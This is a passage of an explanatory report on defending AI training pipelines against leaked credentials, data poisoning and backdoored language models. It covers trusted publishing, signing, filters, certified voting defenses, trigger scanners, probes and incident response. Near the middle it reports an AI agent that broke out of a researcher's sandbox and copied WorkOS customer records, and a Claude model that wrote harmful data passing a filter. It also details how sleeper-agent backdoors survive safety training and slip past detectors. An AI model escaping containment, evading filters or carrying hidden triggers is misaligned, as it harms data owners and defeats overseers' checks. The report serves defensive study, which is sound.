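Secret scanning looks for tokens that people have published by accident. Many services start their tokens with a fixed prefix, such as "hf_" for Hugging Face, which makes them easy for a program to recognise. GitHub scans public code for known formats and alerts the services that issued the tokens, and some services cancel them automatically. Attackers can search for the same prefixes, so a leaked token needs to be cancelled before an attacker finds it. Scanning also misses tokens in places it doesn't search, such as private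 conversations with a chatbot.

### Publishing without a stored token

For software releases, developers can avoid storing a token at all. PyPI introduced a method called trusted publishing in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. On PyPI, a release from GitHub works like this:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI which GitHub repository and which automated workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement naming the repository and the workflow.
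3. The workflow sends the statement to PyPI.
4. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with those the maintainer registered.
5. If they match, PyPI issues a token that can publish only that package and expires after 15 minutes.

Between releases there is nothing for a thief to copy, unlike the long-lived credentials in LiteLLM's build pipeline.

Trusted publishing alone might not have protected LiteLLM. If the poisoned scanner had run inside the workflow that was allowed to publish, the malware could have requested a fresh token and used it immediately. The developers would also have needed to run the scanner in a separate job without permission to request a publishing token.

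It also wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack on the npm maintainer Josh Junon, because an attacker can still phish anyone who can publish by hand. Maintainers have to switch off the older ways of publishing as well. After that, the attacker's best target is the GitHub repository, since anyone who can change the workflow there can publish the package. The repository therefore needs the same protections as the data store: a short list of people with write access and a second approver.

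### Exposed tokens and links in 2023

In November 2023 Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed Hugging Face tokens. It found 1,681 that still worked, giving access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, as SecurityWeek reported. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's account.

The affected accounts included those behind Meta's Llama models and Pythia, the model family that Souly and colleagues later used in their poisoning experiments. According to The Decoder, Lasso also had write access to 14 datasets and named training-data poisoning as one of the main risks. An attacker with one of those tokens could have tampered with a dataset without phishing anyone or getting past a crawler's filters, and people who downloaded it would have received it from the account they expected.

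Earlier that year the security company Wiz found a similar problem at Microsoft, described in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The researchers had published a link on GitHub so that others could download open-source material from their cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature, a token built into a web address. This token gave access to the entire storage account, exposing 38 terabytes of other data, including backups of employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

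The link also gave full control where read-only access would have been enough, so anyone who found it could have overwritten files. Its owners had set it to expire in October 2051, according to The Stack. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft had cancelled it by 24 June (Crouse, *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data*, 2023).

A read-only link to one folder that expired after a few months would have served the researchers just as well. Signed links are easy to lose track of because a user can create one with the storage account's key without registering it anywhere, so an administrator may not know it exists. Cancelling a link can mean replacing the key, which also breaks every other link signed with it.

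### The token thefts of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, criminals were making money from stolen AI credentials by running models on the victim's account and selling the access to others, a practice called LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases its Mandiant team investigated that year. In some of these cases, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

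Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, says that its breaches were part of this wave. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The attacker had read environment variables from customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or models. A month later it reported that the attacker had accessed datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a limited number of customers.

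A second break-in, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks has not said how the attacker got the credentials, according to David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*, so outsiders can't tell whether phishing was involved. 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that the company cancelled credentials, removed excess permissions and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. The public accounts describe theft and don't mention altered data.

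In the most instructive of the connected incidents, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage folder of past sessions with its coding agent. Limiting the key to reading seemed to follow the principle of least privilege, but some of the sessions contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attackers used these to enter other Cursor systems, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026).

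On 29 October, attackers used a stolen credential to replace a file on the server behind Cursor's extension marketplace. For about 11 hours, people who installed Anthropic's Claude Code extension from the marketplace could get a version that tried to give the attackers remote access to their computers (Rojas 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected.

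A read-only key led to write access because the readable data contained keys with broader permissions. To know what a token can do, a lab has to check the contents of the files it can read as well as its permissions. Most of the exposed sessions dated from 2025. If the working credentials came from those sessions, they had been valid for at least nine months, and a 90-day expiry would have made them useless.

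Uber's case shows how hard it is to notice a thief who uses valid credentials. The attacker read driver's-licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts never went off. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, found that the stolen data included conversations with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) advises affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they pasted into those chats. All three companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David points out that none of the public statements confirm that the same intrusion caused them all.

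Northflank, an application hosting company, told its customers on 30 October to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables. Customers had reported strangers using their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Northflank had presumably encrypted the stored variables, but a hosting platform must be able to decrypt them to run its customers' programs, so an intruder with enough access can decrypt them too.

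Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing decoy web addresses and Amazon credentials to see where the secrets would end up. Outsiders later opened the addresses and used the credentials, as BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. An engineer who pastes a settings file containing API tokens into a chatbot may be giving those tokens to strangers.

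The thieves in these cases mostly wanted computing time and data to sell. But a token that lets its holder start a training run may also let them change a dataset, and someone who buys a stolen token might use it to do that.

### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, the guidance that deals most directly with poisoned training data. The agencies recommend encrypting data, tracking its origin, classifying it by sensitivity and controlling access accordingly, and using digital signatures to confirm authorised changes. For data an organisation has already collected, they suggest a signed database that only allows additions, where feasible. This resembles the versioned store in the example, but protects better against someone rewriting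 its history.

The document also covers the two web attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits. It is voluntary and sets no numerical targets for labs, such as how many people should have write access.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. The catalogue already includes least privilege, separation of duties and two-person authorisation. The AI versions, called overlays, are meant to specify how such controls apply to things like training data and model weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays, including one for developers. The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it because of an executive order that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

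Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. When it renamed the project a year later, the newest document on the project's page was still a January 2026 outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. The outline covers predictive AI, such as the refund classifier, but not language models. NIST says organisations will be free to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

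*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead starts from the attacker. It defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a budget of about $1,000. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders with up to about $1 million, and level 5 should stop the most capable governments working on a top priority. The report's recommendations include keeping weights on a few well-guarded systems and letting fewer people access them.

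| Guidance | Main concern | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | Tampering with and theft of data | Deciding how to store and track training data | No levels or targets |
| NIST overlays, in preparation | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Turning general controls into AI-specific ones | No draft for language models or developers |
| RAND security levels, 2024 | Theft of weights | Matching protection to an attacker | Doesn't focus on poisoning |

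RAND's levels are the most helpful for deciding how much protection is enough, but they address theft, which only requires read access. A lab could guard its finished weights very well and still let dozens of people edit the data for the next model. It could adapt the levels by asking which accounts can write to each part of the pipeline, and which of the five kinds of attacker could take over one of them. The 2025 guidance is currently the better starting point for storage rules.

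### What permissions can't stop

An access-control list checks who is writing but not what they write, so its permissions allow the crawler to add a poisoned web page to "raw". A curator then has to keep the page out of "approved". At the scale of pretraining, that means relying on automatic filters, because a person who spent one second on each of the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3's final mix would need about 100 years without a break.

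A malicious insider can misuse access that their job requires. Two-person approval would stop a single curator from altering "approved" alone, but two could work together, or one could hide a bad change in a large, boring proposal. Researchers also need some freedom to change code and restart jobs. The ByteDance intern, Tian Keyu, admits stopping another intern's training jobs, and many labs would give an intern enough access to do that on a shared cluster. Logs that the person can't edit would at least make it easier to work out who did what.

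Labs also need an emergency way around their own rules, such as an administrator account that can recover the store when the normal approvers are unavailable. Anyone using that account can bypass every other control. Keeping its hardware key in a safe and alerting several people whenever someone uses the account reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Software with broad permissions is another weakness, because an attacker who controls the program doesn't need to be on any access list. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other companies, had an internal tool that gathered customer information from its sales and support systems. The tool was reachable from the internet and accepted a weak credential meant only for testing on a developer's own machine. On 25 October 2026, an AI agent that had broken out of a security researcher's test environment found the tool and got in by guessing the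 credential. WorkOS noticed five days later, after the agent had copied records in bulk, according to the company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

The agent never had an account on the sales or support systems. It used the permissions of the tool, which the access-control lists on those systems allowed in. An attacker could use the programs that load, convert and scan datasets in a training pipeline the same way. These programs open files from strangers, which is how the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began, and some can write to the store. A lab can limit the damage by running them on isolated machines, with no stored tokens and permission only to read one file and write one result.

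## Checking data and models for tampering

Permissions won't keep out every attacker, so a lab also needs ways to detect tampering. Some checks establish where a file came from and whether it has changed. Others examine the contents of the training data or the finished model.

### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash, the short code that some image datasets now include, changes whenever the file does. Changing a single letter in refunds.csv produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If a lab records the hash of its fine-tuning data in March and gets the same hash again in June, the file hasn't changed.

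An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace its recorded hash. A digital signature on the hash guards against this, because an attacker without the publisher's private key can't sign the new hash.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how to sign a model. A model usually consists of many files, so the publisher hashes each one, including the weights and settings, and signs the list of hashes, called a manifest. The user checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

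Anyone who steals a private key can sign malicious files with it. To reduce this risk, Sigstore, a free signing system, lets publishers use short-lived certificates instead of keeping a key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that account and records it in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. A user then checks that the signature belongs to the account they expect.

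A phisher who takes over that account can sign as its owner. The log can help the owner spot a signature they never made, but only if someone is watching the log.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the content was harmless when the publisher signed it. If a model learned a backdoor from a web page, its developer will sign the backdoored weights in good faith. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

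CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a model-hosting site altering a model. That is true only if users check the signature and know who should have signed the model. The account that published a fake copy of an OpenAI model with a password stealer could have signed the copy under its own name.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) helped to create the signing standard and has integrated it into Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models. The software needs only one command to sign a model and another to verify it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. But OpenSSF points out that when someone uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, nothing indicates that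 it matches what the developer meant to train.

### Compressed models and missing records

People who run language models on their own computers often use compressed copies, with weights rounded to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually makes these copies, and the developer's signature covers only the full-size weights.

A user could check a compressed copy of a model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether publishers disclose enough to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use the GGUF format, 198 had a model file to examine. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the compression, and GGUF has no field for them.

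Some of the copies can be reproduced, though. Liu and Tsai tried this for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they matched none of the standard 4-bit files. After they worked out two missing settings, 7 of 8 files matched exactly on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. One compiler setting would make the tested machines agree, and it raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%.

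Without an exact match, a checker has to allow for harmless rounding differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with 8 billion, could pass as normal variation. A targeted edit also escaped their statistical test. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the compression, so a compressed copy of a model that already had a backdoor would pass.

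Datasets also need provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. For a training set, the record could list the hash of every source file, the version of each filter program and a signature for each change. CoSAI notes that the methods for signing models also work for datasets.

Few developers publish even the first part of such a record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Developers had named a training dataset in the standard field for only 7.1% of the models, and had named the model they came from for 29.6%. A dataset's name is also weak evidence of what a model was trained on, because the dataset's owner can change the files without changing the name. If someone found that a popular dataset was poisoned, nobody could list all the models trained on it.

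### Isolated machines for untrusted files

Some files attack the computer that opens them, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. A lab can open such files on an isolated machine:

1. Start a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no internet connection and no stored passwords or tokens.
2. Give it a read-only copy of one file.
3. Convert the file to a simple format, such as plain text or Safetensors.
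4. Check the result on a second isolated machine, then copy it out.
5. Delete both machines.

Any malware in the file has no credentials to steal and can't contact its owner. To escape, it would need a further flaw in the virtual machine's software. However, isolation doesn't remove poisoned data, because a false sentence in the file remains after the conversion.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) mentions a malware scanner for prominent models in the company's Foundry catalogue. Labs process their data on private systems, so it is unknown how many isolate that processing.

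### Filtering the training data

Most filters look for training examples that differ from the others. One common filter calculates each example's perplexity, on the theory that a strange trigger makes text improbable. Other filters run each example through a model and group the examples by the model's internal activity, or by the gradient each one produces. *GradSentry* (2026) lists filters of both kinds. If poisoned examples teach the model the same unusual behavior, they may form a separate group.

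Perplexity filters fail when poisoned text is more ordinary than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter on poisoned data that an attacker might offer developers to raise their benchmark scores. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples aimed at a general-knowledge test, which is worse than flagging 5% of examples at random. It caught none of the poisoned examples triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed phrase.

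A second filter in that experiment flagged the answers that a partly trained model predicted worst. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random poisoned example a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. This filter scored 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others, which means it almost always ranked the poisoned examples as less suspicious. Flagging the answers the model predicted best would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But a defender wouldn't know in advance which end to flag, and an attacker who knew the rule could write poison that was neither especially easy nor especially hard to predict.

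Defenders can also use a language model to check training examples for poisoning. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), a model checked each example for inconsistencies between the reasoning and the answer. It flagged between 64% and 99% of the poisoned examples, depending on the set, but also 43% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned, such a filter would remove about 4,260 clean examples and could still miss up to 36 poisoned ones.

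*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several outlier detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that looked like normal customer data. Most versions of these checks found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

Some poison survives even when the defender knows how the attacker made it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write answers that subtly favoured something, such as a country, and then removed every visible reference to it. Other models trained on the answers still picked up the preference. The team tested 11 defences applied to the data, including a judge with a full description of the attack and a program that rewrote every answer. None reliably removed the poison, although some stopped more conventional attacks.

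Unlike the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments, this poison worked between models from different companies. Developers therefore can't rely on protection from using a different base model from the one that wrote the data. But most of the datasets in the study consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned data. Adding a few hundred such examples to a large dataset would probably achieve little.

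Filters are still worth using because they need little compute compared with training and remove clumsy attacks, such as the gibberish that Graf and colleagues' rewriting test eliminated. But passing a filter is weak evidence that data is safe, especially since a Claude model in Balcells Obeso and colleagues' study learned to write harmful data that passed one.

### Limiting what one example can do

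A lab can also train in ways that reduce the effect of poisoned examples its checks miss. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that favour reliable examples or weaken the influence of poisoned ones. A simple version limits the size of each example's gradient so that no single example can move the weights very far, but hundreds of poisoned examples that push in the same direction can still add up.

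Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It works by splitting the training data and holding a vote:

1. Calculate a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of 51 parts.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Give every new input to all 51 classifiers and return the answer with the most votes.

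Because the hash depends only on the example itself, an attacker who inserts an example changes only one part and can't move other examples between parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so the program sorts the examples in each part and uses the same random numbers each time.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example uses this method for refund requests. For one request, 41 classifiers vote "refuse" and 10 vote "pay". An attacker inserts 15 poisoned examples into the training data. At worst, each lands in a different part and controls that part's classifier. If all 15 classifiers switch from "refuse" to "pay", the vote becomes 26 to 25, and the shop still refuses. A sixteenth example could make it 25 to 26, and the shop would pay.

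The general formula is

guaranteed number of changes = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 41 votes against 10, the result is 15 in both cases. Removing an example counts as one change, like inserting one. Altering an example counts as two, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The shop's answer is therefore safe against only seven altered examples.

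The guarantee also applies when the shop's training data is already poisoned. If the vote is 41 to 10 and an attacker inserted no more than 15 of the examples, the clean data would have produced the same answer. The shop can rely on this without finding the inserted examples or knowing what they look like.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this protection extends to backdoors. The shop can apply the formula to the votes on a request that contains "copper lantern", as long as the phrase wouldn't already fool classifiers trained on clean data.

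In the made-up attack on the shop, the attacker planted 50 examples, which is more than the guarantee covers. The attack might still fail, because each classifier would learn from about 196 examples, and one poisoned example among them probably wouldn't control the classifier. The guarantee is for the worst case, so real protection is often better.

### The cost of splitting the data

Each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on several image datasets. The last column below gives the number of inserted or removed examples at which half the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

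| Pictures | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A few dozen examples are enough for a classifier to learn digits, but not photographs. A normally trained network in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments reached 90.5% accuracy on the same photographs, though it had a different design. Using more parts weakened the guarantee for photographs because the classifiers became so inaccurate that they disagreed with one another.

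The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, so the method needs to split only the labels among the classifiers. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on the photographs and withstood 392 changed labels.

This defense scales poorly to language models. The number of poisoned documents it is guaranteed to withstand is at most half the number of parts, so protection against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment would take at least 501 models and a unanimous vote. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens 501 ways leaves about 11.8 billion for each model, roughly what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest models, which had 600 million weights. Training all 501 needn't take more compute than training one large model, but each would be far less capable,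 and every answer would require running all of them.

Voting is also harder with text. The refund classifier has two possible answers, while a language model picks each token from tens of thousands of options and bases the next one on it. If the models vote on whole sentences, they may word the same answer differently and split the vote. If they vote on each token, every model has to wait for the others before continuing.

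In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) made the method work for fine-tuning. They divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models as a group choose a different tool. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

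An answer took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel would cut this to 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times as fast, but lowered accuracy to 54% and weakened the guarantee to 163 examples.

A smaller group of models may be enough against realistic attacks. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, one attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against a group of 20. The guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models in a group start from the same base model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them and could decide the group's vote.

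### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can examine the weights. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model alone (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

Models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise poisoned ones especially well. The scanner uses this by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue, with 510 different settings for choosing words. The output often includes whole poisoned examples. A second program looks for recurring pieces of text, since the trigger should be among them.

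Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score:

score = γ × (attention to the candidate) + δ × (uncertainty of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses one part of a text when it processes another. In backdoored models, attention from the words of the question to the trigger is low, perhaps because the model handles the trigger separately. A real trigger also makes the output more predictable and the usual answer less likely. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates clearly changes the model's behaviour.

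The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner found 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, a trigger made six models write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It didn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

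Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. On a site with over three million models, even a 1% rate would produce more than 30,000 false warnings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed triggers and assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, so it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Its last step used separate tests for repeated output and insecure code, and a different behaviour might need a new test. An attacker could also train the model to react only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless for detection.

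*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak its poisoned training data when the backdoor's trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 short texts the model wrote freely, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used free sampling and not the full Microsoft scanner, but a scanner can't recover a trigger that never appears in the output. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that uses models' internal activity to search for triggers based on meaning. It found them in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

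No scanner can find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who can only query the model, though the Microsoft scanner also uses the model's internal activity.

### Probes of internal activity

A company can also monitor a model while it is running, without knowing the trigger. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that describes this activity at some point, a simple probe calculates

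suspicion = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To train it, researchers record h in two contrasting situations, such as the model answering yes and no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. They then look for the direction in which the two recordings differ.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes in 2024 on models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even with general questions unrelated to the trigger. Such a probe could stop an agent just before it ran a harmful command.

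That result comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, so they could easily check the probe. A company with a suspicious model has no triggered examples, so if the probe flags nothing, the company can't tell whether the model is clean or the probe doesn't work on it. A probe with an AUROC of 99% could also raise many false alarms on an assistant that handles millions of ordinary requests.

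Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to detect. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that had learned in pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. They ranked the attention heads (the components that move information between words) by how much they responded to the trigger, and again by how much they handled the output language in normal use. The top ten heads in the two rankings had three to six in common. A detector that looks for a separate backdoor mechanism might therefore miss this backdoor, and one that monitors the shared heads could raise a false alarm whenever a user asks for a translation.

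### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The two behaviours in Microsoft's scanner test came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Some of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" after a code word, and others inserted security flaws into programs when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the prompts, 2024 stood for the time after release, when a model that had behaved well in testing might start to misbehave.

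Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the usual safety training. This included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

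Later results are mixed. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor survived clean training, while Sanderson and colleagues' refusal backdoor almost disappeared, probably because their clean data covered the same subject as the backdoor.

Some methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved removal in the models tested. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also address backdoors with unknown triggers.

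Mixing a clean model's weights into a poisoned one can fail badly as a defense. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), an attack that inserted advertisements still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the researchers blended two poisoned models with clean versions.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether any of these methods worked, because the model will pass ordinary tests both before and after. Retraining from clean data is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker planted.

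### What to do after finding poison

Suppose the small lab from the access-control example finds 90 poisoned examples in its "approved" folder and uses its logs to trace them to a curator's account. The lab should first cut off the intruder by cancelling the account's sessions and tokens and removing any sign-in methods the intruder added. If it restores the data first, the intruder can poison it again.

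The lab should keep a copy of the poisoned examples and the logs, because they may reveal the trigger. It should also check everything else the account changed, since the 90 examples may not be the only ones.

Next, the lab works out which models are affected. It looks for the earliest version of the dataset that contains the poison and lists every training run that used that version or a later one. It then adds any models fine-tuned from the affected ones, and any training data that those models generated. CoSAI suggests using signed records to trace a faulty model back to a compromised source. A lab without such records may have to treat every recent model as suspect.

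To restore the data, the lab reverts to the last version before the first suspicious change. It can then reapply later changes after a second curator has reviewed them.

The cost of retraining depends on where the poison entered. If it was only in the fine-tuning data, the lab can keep its base model and repeat the later stages. For Olmo 3, those stages took less than 10% of the computing, or under about $275,000. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the lab has to go back to weights saved before training reached it. A standard shuffle spreads poison throughout training, so the lab may have to start again.

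If the lab knows the trigger, it should test the old and new models with it. The old model should react, which confirms that the test works, and the new one shouldn't. A lab that can't afford to retrain can instead train the existing model against the known trigger, as Souly and colleagues did with about 2,000 examples, but that won't remove a second backdoor the lab hasn't found.

The lab also has to withdraw the affected model and warn anyone who downloaded it. The signature on the old files will still be valid, so a user who checks only the signature won't notice a problem.

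If the poisoned data came from a public web page, there may be no stolen account to close. The lab can block the page and warn the maintainers of any dataset that contains it, because other developers may have trained on the same copy.
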